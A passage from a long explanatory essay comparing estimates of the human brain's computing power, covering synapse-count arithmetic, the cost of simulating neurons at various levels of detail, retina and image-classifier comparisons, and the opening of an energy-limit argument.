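| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 |

Some of the totals don't follow from their inputs. Mead's inputs multiply to 10^17, ten times the figure he printed. He probably meant 10^15 synapses, which would give his total. Bostrom's inputs give 2.5×10^17, which he rounded down to 10^17. Freitas's arithmetic is correct, but he assumed 10^10 neurons, about a ninth of the modern count.

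Freitas's and Bostrom's estimates differ the most, by a factor of 160,000 before rounding. Bostrom assumed 50 times as many synapses, a firing rate 10 times as high and 320 times as many operations per event. The last factor is the largest, and it comes mostly from how they converted bits into operations, which neither based on a model of what a synapse does. Freitas counted one bit per event and divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers of his day handled 64 bits at a time, while Bostrom counted every bit as an operation.

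If every event counts as one operation, the totals equal the events column, and the gap between Freitas and Bostrom shrinks to a factor of 500. Excluding Freitas because of his neuron count and Mead because of his slip leaves a range of 10^15 to 5×10^16. If the remaining estimates also used the same firing rate, they would differ only in their synapse counts, which span a factor of ten. Carlsmith attributes the variation among such estimates mainly to synapse counts and firing rates. He is right about Merkle, Kurzweil and Tegmark, who all counted one operation per event, but he understates how much the choice of unit matters at the extremes.

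Correcting the firing rates lowers most of the totals. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, Merkle's estimate falls to between 10^14 and 10^15, and Bostrom's to between 2.5×10^14 and 2.5×10^15. Kurzweil's falls furthest, to between 10^13 and 10^14. Sarpeshkar's would still reach 10^16 at 1 Hz, because he counted many more operations per event.

The estimate depends heavily on how many calculations are assumed per synaptic event. In 2005, Kurzweil kept his earlier synapse count and firing rate but allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions between inputs in the dendrites, which raised his total to 10^19 calculations per second.

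### Why agreement between these estimates is weak evidence

Merkle, Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar all arrived at totals between 10^16 and 6×10^16 operations per second, partly because differences in their assumptions happen to cancel. Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many synapses as Merkle but had them firing 20 times as fast. Sarpeshkar assumed about an eighth as many synaptic events per second as Merkle but counted 50 times as many operations for each event. The three totals therefore don't confirm one another as strongly as they may seem to.

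Better inputs wouldn't remove the larger problem, which is that these estimates would all be wrong if counting synaptic events were the wrong approach. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Carlsmith makes this point himself, and his figures for the V100 chip show how large a shared error could be. Multiplying the chip's 2×10^10 transistors by 10^9 clock cycles per second, at one FLOP per transistor per cycle, gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Everyone who used this formula would get the same answer, which is 200,000 times too high.

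For the brain, the estimate could be too high or too low. Bostrom regarded his total as an upper bound, because large pools of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from noise. If so, a program might replace a thousand neurons with a much smaller computation. Recordings give this some support: the activity of a few thousand neighbouring neurons seems to vary along only about ten dimensions. The estimate could be too low because the formula leaves out everything that doesn't happen at an ordinary synapse. Glial cells also respond to signals, and neurons release slower chemical messengers that spread to many cells at once. Carlsmith doubts that these would raise the total much. Glia are about as numerous as neurons but use far less energy, and releasing a single packet of one kind of messenger may take around 400 spikes.

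In the same article, Merkle made a more useful check by estimating the number of synaptic events without counting synapses. He treated each millimetre of an insulated axon as a capacitor that discharges and recharges when a spike passes, using about 5×10^-15 joules. If 10 of the brain's 25 watts go to this, spikes can travel a combined 2×10^15 millimetres per second. He estimated the distance between synapses from the time people take to recognise an image, about 100 milliseconds. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses and travels about 100 millimetres, so he assumed one synapse per millimetre. This gives 2×10^15 synaptic events per second, a fifth of his other figure.

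The weak step is the spacing between synapses, because Merkle counted only the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, while each spike also reaches thousands of synapses on the axon's other branches. His energy figure is no more reliable, because it covers only the axon. Lennie's later energy budget includes the energy synapses use and gives about 40 times fewer events for the cortex. The near-agreement between Merkle's two methods is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

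AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates how fast the brain passes messages around its network, in traversed edges per second. AI Impacts calls this a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation. The method is independent in how it converts brain activity into computer performance, but its figure for the brain is again the number of spikes reaching synapses, so an error in the synapse count or the firing rate would affect it too.

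### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith weighed the synapse-count estimates alongside other methods and more than 30 expert interviews. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, given suitable software, which could be extremely difficult to produce. He put the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. That upper limit comes mainly from arguments about energy, not from the formula.

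These are judgements about what would be enough by any method. Carlsmith gave more detailed probabilities for the narrower question of the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
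| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |
| Above 10^21 | about 5% |

The median is around 10^15 operations per second. A machine that doesn't model every neuron might need fewer, and Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that the brain's tasks can be done without modelling each one.

The probabilities are his own degrees of belief, which he says kept shifting even late in the project. He is a philosopher, not a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. For the model to need less than 10^13 FLOP/s, synapses would have to receive fewer spikes than he assumed, or one FLOP would have to cover several spikes. He gives 20% to the range from 10^17 to 10^21 mainly because synapses might need updating at every time-step, or imitating a single neuron might take a large artificial network.

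## How much of a neuron's detail has to be computed

The largest disagreement among estimates of the brain's computing power is over how much of a neuron's biology a computer has to reproduce. Counting synaptic events accounts for the signals a neuron receives, but the neuron must still combine them and either fire or not. Neuroscientists model that step with anything from a single comparison to thousands of linked differential equations. Running these models for 10^11 neurons would take from 10^13 to very roughly 10^24 FLOP/s, depending on the model.

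Computing whether neurons fire can take as much work as computing all the synapses, even though the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. A synapse may need computation only when a spike arrives, while most neuron models need an update at every time-step, often 1,000 or more times a second. This difference in update frequency roughly offsets the difference in number.

### From a simple threshold to ion channels

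The cheapest model on Carlsmith's list is a threshold unit of the kind common in artificial neural networks. It takes the sum of the inputs, which the synapse count has already paid for, and outputs zero if the sum is below the threshold. That costs about one FLOP. With an update every 10 milliseconds, the whole brain needs

10^11 neurons × 100 updates per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s.

A threshold unit keeps no record of earlier inputs. The integrate-and-fire model adds a voltage that rises and falls with the input, leaks away over time and resets after a spike. It still misses common behaviour, such as neurons that respond quickly to a steady input and then slow down. In 2003 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published a model that captures this with one more variable. Write v for the voltage, I for the input current and u for a quantity that builds up with activity and holds the voltage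 down:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 millivolts the neuron fires, v drops to a value c, and u rises by d. Changing a, b, c and d produces different types of neuron. Simulating one neuron for one millisecond takes 13 FLOPs, so simulating 10^11 neurons in real time takes about 10^15 FLOP/s.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, describes a neuron's ion channels. At each step, the program calculates how far the sodium and potassium channels are open, how much current flows through them, and how the new voltage will open or close them. In the single-compartment version, the whole cell has one voltage. Each 0.1-millisecond step takes 120 FLOPs per neuron, which comes to about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

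These computing requirements come from a comparison Izhikevich made in 2004. *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reproduces it. Izhikevich credited his own model with 21 features of real neurons and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which needs about 90 times as much computation, with 19. He was rating his own work, and a missing feature in his chart can mean only that he hadn't found the right settings in a reasonable time. His figures also leave out the computation needed to model dendrites.

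Compartmental models include the dendrites, which the simplest models leave out. They divide the cell into many short sections, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and calculate the currents that flow between neighbouring sections. Neuroscientists often use compartmental models as the standard for testing simpler ones.

### A deep network in place of one neuron

The best-known evidence that imitating a neuron takes a lot of computation comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They fed random spikes into the synapses of a compartmental model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire.

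In the first test of the method, a network with a single hidden unit was enough to predict the spikes of an integrate-and-fire neuron. Its AUC was 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above one without.

The pyramidal cell was much harder to model. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer failed at every size tested. A temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters to a sliding window of recent input, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It reached an AUC of 0.9911 and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. An AUC that high is less impressive than it sounds when spikes are rare, because a network that wrongly predicted a spike in just 0.2% of milliseconds would add about two false spikes per second.

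Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate. The current through them lasts for tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage, which neighbouring synapses affect. When the researchers removed these currents, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the cell.

Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs to run, and Beniaguev told him the figure looked about right. In the first layer, 128 channels each combine 1,278 inputs over 35 time points:

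1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-accumulates.

The other six layers each combine 128 channels over 35 time points, adding 3.4 million multiply-accumulates. The total is about 10^7 per millisecond, or 10^10 per second. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^21 per second, or 2×10^21 FLOP/s if each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. At 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, a V100 could run about 5,000 neurons.

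The compartmental model was slower still. An earlier version of the paper reported that the network ran about 2,000 times as fast, and from this Carlsmith guessed that the compartmental model would need 10^24 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He marked the figure with question marks, and it is probably too high. Running time depends on how well a program uses its hardware, so it is a poor substitute for counting operations. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about 10^4 compartments per neuron. At Hodgkin-Huxley's 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond for each, the brain would need

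10^11 × 10^4 × 1,200 × 1,000 = 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s.

Their own report gives 10^22 in one table and 1.2×10^18 in another, apparently because they mixed up rates per millisecond and per second. Compartments with more kinds of ion channel would need more operations, but each would need nearly a thousand times as many to bring the total to 10^24.

### Imitating the same neuron more cheaply

Beniaguev and his co-authors called their network's size an upper bound, because a smaller one might work as well, and they released their data so that others could look for one. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a smaller model that met the same standard of accuracy on the same simulated cell.

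The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) model carries the neuron's state forward in time, whereas a convolutional network has to reconstruct it from a window of past inputs. In the ELM model, each arriving spike leaves a trace that fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The model also has 20 memory units, each holding a number that decays at its own learned rate. Every millisecond, a small network with 40 hidden units takes the traces and the memory as input and computes how the memory changes. The model then uses the memory to predict the voltage and the chance of a spike.

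This model needs about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with around 10 million for the convolutional network. Spieler and colleagues shrank it further by grouping neighbouring synapses into 45 branches and adding up the inputs within each. This version, Branch-ELM, has about 8,000 parameters, and a smaller Branch-ELM with 5,329 still met the standard.

Each parameter is used in roughly one multiply-accumulate (two FLOPs) per millisecond. The 53,000-parameter model therefore needs about 10^5 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, or 10^19 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Branch-ELM needs about 1.6×10^4 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, or 2×10^18 FLOP/s in total, a thousandth of the original estimate of 2×10^21. The neuron being modeled is the same, so most of the original estimate was due to the type of network used to model it.

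| Model | FLOPs per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Branch-ELM (Spieler and colleagues) | 1.6×10^4 | 2×10^18 |
| ELM (Spieler and colleagues) | 10^5 | 10^19 |
| Seven-layer network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | 2×10^7 | 2×10^21 |
| Compartmental model, by counting operations | 1.2×10^7 | 10^21 |
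| Compartmental model, from running time (Carlsmith) | 10^10 | 10^24 |

Two more reductions look reasonable. Branch-ELM sums the inputs on each branch, and all its traces fade at the same rate, so a program could keep one fading total per branch and change it only when a spike arrives. That leaves about 3,400 multiply-accumulates per millisecond, or 7×10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The modeled cell is also a large cortical neuron, while most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells. If only the 16 billion cortical neurons need this much computation, the total is about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

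Simple models did poorly on this test, though. A standard integrate-and-fire neuron fitted to the same data reached an AUC of only 0.91, and its typical voltage error was more than three times that of the 5,329-parameter model. Spieler and colleagues found that an accurate copy needed 10 to 20 memory units and had to combine its inputs in a strongly non-linear way.

Human neurons may also take more computation to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applies the convolutional method to cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. Networks of every depth tested predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. The study attributes this to the human cell's larger and more complex dendrites and to NMDA currents that respond more steeply to voltage. But this kind of network overestimated the computation needed for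 the rat cell by a factor of a thousand, so the results are a better guide to the relative difficulty of imitating human and rat cells than to the number of FLOPs a human cell needs.

All these experiments also compare one computer model with another. Nobody can yet record every input to a living neuron, so nobody knows how closely the compartmental models match real neurons. Copying a neuron's output exactly may also be unnecessary for doing its job. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, an article from the Jerusalem brain research centre where Beniaguev worked, equates one cortical neuron with around 600 to 900 simple artificial units, but leaves open which of the neuron's abilities the brain uses. Beniaguev and his co-authors suggested testing this directly by trying to teach a real pyramidal neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single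 neuron could do it.

### Below the level of the cell

Simulating what happens inside the compartments takes far more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the FLOP/s needed to emulate a human brain at increasingly fine levels of detail.

| Level | What the program updates | Updates per second | Published FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 10^15 |
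| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Small molecules of metabolism | 10^18 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 states | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

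Most of the final jump in required computing power comes from the shorter time-step. Single molecules are 10^4 times as numerous as the items one level up, but the program has to update them a billion times as often. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures quite debatable. They mainly wanted to estimate when emulation would become affordable, and they expected that needing ten times as much computing power would delay it by only about five years.

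In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants placed the necessary detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s on this scale. A later Future of Humanity Institute model of when emulation might arrive centred its assumptions on detailed electrophysiology because of that consensus. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and they were discussing how to copy a particular brain, which may take more detail than matching what brains can do.

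### What dendrites add

Much of the argument for computing neurons in detail is based on dendrites. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced their own spikes five times as often as the cell body during deep sleep, and ten times as often while the animals explored. The researchers suggested that these spikes could account for most of the energy neural tissue uses. If so, the spikes probably do something important, since energy is scarce.

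Dendrites might also help with learning. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) simulated neurons that receive sensory input in one compartment and feedback from higher areas in another. This separation let neurons in different layers coordinate changes to their synapses, and the network learned to classify images better than a single-layer one. The result supports giving neurons a few compartments, which adds little computation, but not simulating thousands of sections in each.

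Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the question and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, offered Carlsmith a general reason to expect dendrites to add little. Most proposed dendritic computations add up a group of inputs and pass the sum through a non-linear function. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more groups than inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition costs one FLOP and a non-linear function costs 10. Without dendrites, an update takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs. With 10 groups of 100 inputs, it takes

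10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs.

Even with a separate group for every input, the cost rises only about elevenfold.

The weakness of this argument is that it compares dendrites with a program that adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, a program that handles only arriving spikes does about one addition per millisecond, so 100 dendritic groups at 11 FLOPs each would account for most of the computation. That still comes to only 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical of this kind of argument and didn't think it obvious that even the usual compartmental models capture what a neuron does.

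Complicated biology can also carry out a simple calculation. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions. Researchers think the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body amounts to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. A program could do that arithmetic directly in a few FLOPs.

### Molecules and glia

Synapses contain intricate molecular machinery that neuroscientists don't understand well. Eric Jonas, one of the researchers Carlsmith interviewed, had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron could store. But much of this chemistry takes seconds or longer. In 2014 the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla estimated that it performs about a million computations per second in each neuron. If each computation takes one FLOP, the whole brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, about the same as in a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation. Simulating individual molecules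 would take vastly more computation, but would be necessary only if their individual movements affected the signals a cell sends.

Glial cells may do more than support neurons. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes track evidence that the animal's actions aren't working, then change its behaviour. Some astrocytes respond within about 120 milliseconds of nearby neural activity, which is faster than researchers once thought. Astrocytes make up perhaps 20 to 40% of the brain's roughly 85 billion glia. Even if each one took as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, they would add only 2×10^16 to 4×10^16 FLOP/s. Glia would change the total much only if one astrocyte took far more computation than one neuron.

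### Timing, noise and redundancy

Simulating even simple neurons can take much more computation when timing must be precise. A 1998 study found that some simulations of large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons reproduce synchronisation correctly only with very short time-steps, which can mean a thousandth of a millisecond. At 5 FLOPs per step, shortening the step from one millisecond to that length raises the requirement for 10^11 neurons from 5×10^14 to 5×10^17 FLOP/s. Better numerical methods may avoid some of this increase. Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps for his networks, which recognise digits and continue sequences.

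There is also reason to doubt that the brain depends on the exact time of every spike. When Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike in a simulation with millions of them, the whole pattern of firing reorganised within half a second. Random molecular events constantly shift spikes in real brains, yet people still think normally. Sandberg has argued more generally that a brain whose behaviour depended on microscopic details would be erratic. This is a strong argument against having to reproduce the exact path of every molecule, but a weaker one against having to model dendrites, because some apparent noise in a neuron's response may come from inputs that the experimenter couldn't see.

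Redundancy is another reason to think that simpler models could work. Bostrom suggested that a program could replace whole pools of neurons. In a crab's stomach, about 30 neurons produce rhythms that control its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different cells and synapses could produce similar rhythms, so the details of single cells can matter little. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out that the biological details also help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do. A simplification that works for one behaviour may therefore fail for another.

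Artificial neural networks provide the most practical evidence that simple units are enough. The function each unit applies to its summed inputs is so basic that engineers can often swap it for another with little effect. These networks can do many more tasks now than when Carlsmith made this argument in 2020. Nobody has found a comparable use for the extra detail in the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and Christiano said he found it hard to describe any task for which that detail would make the model a better building block. The success of artificial networks doesn't show that one simple unit can replace one biological neuron, however, so a machine might need many more units than the brain has neurons.

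Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model needs. Anthony Zador thinks integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, are adequate. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, prefers to plan for the worst case until someone shows which details can be left out. Erik De Schutter argues that evolution works by adding complexity, and that many common simplifications rest more on habit than on evidence. Carlsmith treats Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default and Hodgkin-Huxley as more than enough, so his range for firing decisions stops at 10^17 FLOP/s. Branch-ELM, which appeared three years later, makes that limit easier to defend than it was in 2020, when the only comparable network implied 10^21 FLOP/s.

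### What a chip's transistors show

Counting one operation per transistor per clock tick overstates the V100's speed by a factor of 200,000, because a circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of transistors, and many other transistors store data, move it around or sit idle. Nearly all of them serve a purpose, but a program that reproduces the chip's arithmetic doesn't have to simulate each one.

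So a brain with a huge number of active parts doesn't necessarily take a huge number of FLOPs to match. Thagard's figure of 10^21, which counts proteins as processors, assumes that it does. But the V100 example doesn't show how much detail a model of the brain can leave out. Engineers designed the V100 so that programmers could ignore its transistors, whereas there was no evolutionary pressure to make neurons as easy to simplify. The factor of 200,000 therefore applies only to this chip. The high estimates may also still describe enough computation to match the brain, provided their models are accurate.

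The V100's purpose is documented, but neuroscientists have to work out the brain's function from its parts, and they may not have the right tools. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, an old microprocessor that runs *Donkey Kong*. They could observe and change anything in the chip, and they found interesting patterns, but they did not learn how it organises its processing.

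Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing this more directly, by simulating a small brain in as much detail as possible and then removing detail until its behaviour changes. Researchers can already vary the complexity of neurons in artificial networks. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) varies the number of memory units per neuron separately from the number of neurons in networks of ELM neurons, while keeping the number of synapses per neuron fixed. It reports that the benefit of matching a neuron's inputs to the layout of the senses depends on how complex the neuron is. If that also holds in brains, researchers can't determine how much detail each neuron needs by studying neurons one at a time.

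## Estimates that do not count synapses

Since synapse-count estimates could all share the same error, researchers have also looked at software that already does part of what the brain does, the energy the brain uses, and the rate at which it moves information.

### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec based the best-known functional estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its roughly 10^8 light-sensitive cells pass signals through several layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one small patch of the image. In Moravec's account, it signals either an edge, where brightness changes across the patch, or motion, where brightness changes over time.

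Robot vision programs detect edges and motion too. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reports that they need about 100 computer instructions for each detection. He assumed ten images per second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. The retina then needs

10^6 nerve fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec's figure for the whole brain is 10^14.

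Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3×10^12 instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate, according to a version of the argument from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that share of his brain to chess. But a better chess program would have won with less computing power, which would have made the share smaller without any change in Kasparov's brain.

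Merkle used the same approach with different numbers. He assumed 100 additions per ganglion cell, 100 times a second, which gives 10^10 additions per second for the retina. He then scaled this up to the brain by neuron count instead of volume. With 10^8 neurons in the retina and 10^10 to 10^12 in the brain, the result is 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second. The modern count of 86 billion neurons narrows this to about 10^13.

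Both men left out much of what the retina does. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash is missing, and adapt to enormous changes in brightness. Ten images per second may also be too few, since people can notice flicker at up to about 50 per second.

### Newer models of the retina

Neuroscientists now train artificial neural networks to predict the ganglion cells' spikes directly. An older type of model, which applies one filter to the image and passes the result through a threshold, works for simple patterns such as uniform flashes but does badly on natural scenes. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, conclude that predicting responses to natural moving scenes seems to take a network of at least three layers. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) reports that such networks can predict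 the cells' responses nearly as well as the variability of those responses allows.

Carlsmith worked out what two of these networks would imply for the brain. One, published by Maheswaranathan and colleagues in 2019, has three layers and predicts the responses of salamander ganglion cells. Its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at more than 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. Predicting one cell's responses for one second takes about 2×10^10 FLOPs, mostly in the first layer, which many cells can share. If 2,500 cells share a network, each needs only about 10^7 FLOP/s, so a retina with a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s. With ten cells per network, as in a typical experiment, it would need 2×10^15 FLOP/s.

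The other, from Batty and colleagues in 2017, was trained on primate cells and captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. It has two layers of 50 units, which take as input a patch of 31 × 31 pixels and their own previous values. One step takes about 10^5 FLOPs and covers 0.83 milliseconds, so the network needs about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how many cells could share a network and assumed one per cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

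These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. The choice of how to scale from retina to brain adds up to three more orders of magnitude:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec (10^9) | From Maheswaranathan and colleagues (10^13) | From Batty and colleagues (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^17 |
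| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^18 | 4×10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

Even the mass ratio is uncertain, because published weights for the retina range from 0.02 to 0.4 grams. Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that retinal and brain tissue have different structures, and preferred to scale by neuron count. Scaling by synapses gives the highest totals, but it relies on the uncertain synapse count that this method was supposed to avoid.

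The retina is not typical of the brain. It learns less than the cortex, has fewer connections, and sends signals mostly in one direction. These differences suggest that the cortex needs more computation per neuron. But Moravec argued that evolution probably gave the retina more computation than average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival.

Carlsmith treats the high figures as weak evidence, with good reason. Nobody designed these networks to be small, and Virgili and Marre point out that many different settings of such a network produce the same output, so its size is a poor guide to how much the retina computes. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten colour images a second at 224 × 224 pixels, which includes detecting edges. The salamander network needs twice that for a black-and-white image of 50 × 50 pixels. Branch-ELM later used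 a thousandth of the computation to match the first network trained to imitate a cortical neuron. If the retina networks are equally oversized, the estimates based on them fall from a range of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s to a range of 10^13 to 10^17.

They might also be too small. Researchers have tested them on a narrow range of scenes, and Virgili and Marre warn that they often generalise poorly to other scenes.

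### Comparing the visual cortex with image classifiers

The visual cortex does more complicated work than the retina, and software can do some of it. Networks trained to label photographs develop units that respond to edges, curves and colours, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The activity of these units also helps predict how real neurons fire. In one study of monkeys, a classifier's units explained 51.6% of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process visual input.

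A functional estimate of this kind divides the computation a machine needs for a task by the share of the brain that does the same task:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for the machine ÷ share of the brain.

People can recognise about ten images a second, and EfficientNet-B2 labels photographs about as accurately as people do on the standard test with 1,000 categories. At ten images a second, EfficientNet-B2 uses 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If classifying images takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, it takes 0.01 to 0.1% of the whole brain's capacity, and matching the whole brain would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

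Carlsmith then raised the machine's requirement, because human vision is better than the test suggests. People recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, and they cope better with unfamiliar views. On a set of photographs designed to avoid the usual angles and backgrounds, classifiers' performance fell by 40 to 45%. He tried three combinations:

| Share of visual capacity used | Share of the brain | Increase in FLOP/s for human quality | FLOP/s for the brain |
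|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of visual cortex | 0.1 to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 1% of visual cortex | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 1% of V1 | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

Carlsmith admits that he made up both inputs. They are hard to improve because the visual cortex doesn't seem to have a separate part for labelling images. In mice, V1 neurons also respond to the animal's movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. In the monkey study, what the animal saw explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the 307 neurons. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A cautious-sounding answer, such as a millionth, may be no more meaningful than any other.

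### Drexler's comparison across several tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, tried to avoid this problem by comparing several tasks. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he asked whether a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, which then cost about $150,000, exceeds the brain's basic capacity. For each task, he compared the fraction of the machine it would occupy with the fraction of the brain's activity it might take.

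The speech-recognition program Deep Speech 2, for example, needs 10^9 FLOP/s to transcribe one speaker in real time, which is a millionth of the machine's capacity. Drexler guessed that the same task takes about a tenth of the cortex devoted to hearing and word meaning. That cortex is about 1% of the brain, so the task would take about a thousandth of the brain, and the machine would have about 1,000 times the brain's capacity. The table includes his other two comparisons and an earlier estimate by Ray Kurzweil.

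| Task | FLOP/s for the machine | Assumed share of the brain | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech (Drexler) | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Labelling images (Drexler) | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 |
| Translating a sentence per second (Drexler) | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10^11 | 0.1% | 10^14 |

Drexler argued that his percentages would have to be wrong by a lot, and in the same direction, to change the conclusion. For the brain to need more than 10^15 FLOP/s, speech recognition would have to take less than a millionth of its activity, image labelling less than a hundred-thousandth, and translation less than a ten-thousandth.

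This is a good argument if the machines do the same tasks. Drexler's and Carlsmith's image comparisons both start with 10^10 FLOP/s and assume 1% of the visual cortex, but Carlsmith's middle estimate is 100 to 1,000 times higher. Most of the difference is the factor of 100 that Carlsmith added for human quality. Drexler's sample also leans towards low estimates because he could include only tasks that machines already did well, which are likely to be those that need the least computation.

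More capable models could help with that problem, but recent papers mostly reuse older figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a unit for comparing civilisations' computing power, and says there is no canonical answer to how much the brain computes.

A newer comparison could use language models, as in this rough calculation. A model that uses 10^11 parameters to produce each word fragment, with one multiply-accumulate per parameter, would need 10^12 FLOP/s to produce five fragments a second, roughly the pace of speech. The whole brain would then need 10^13 FLOP/s if the model did the work of a tenth of it, or 10^15 if the model did the work of a thousandth. Choosing which part of the brain to compare is even harder for language models than for image classifiers, because language models do so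 many different things.

### The limit set by energy

Researchers can use physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation without knowing how the brain works. Computers routinely lose information. For example, someone who sees only that a sum is 5 can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that losing each bit this way requires a minimum amount of energy, now called the Landauer limit.

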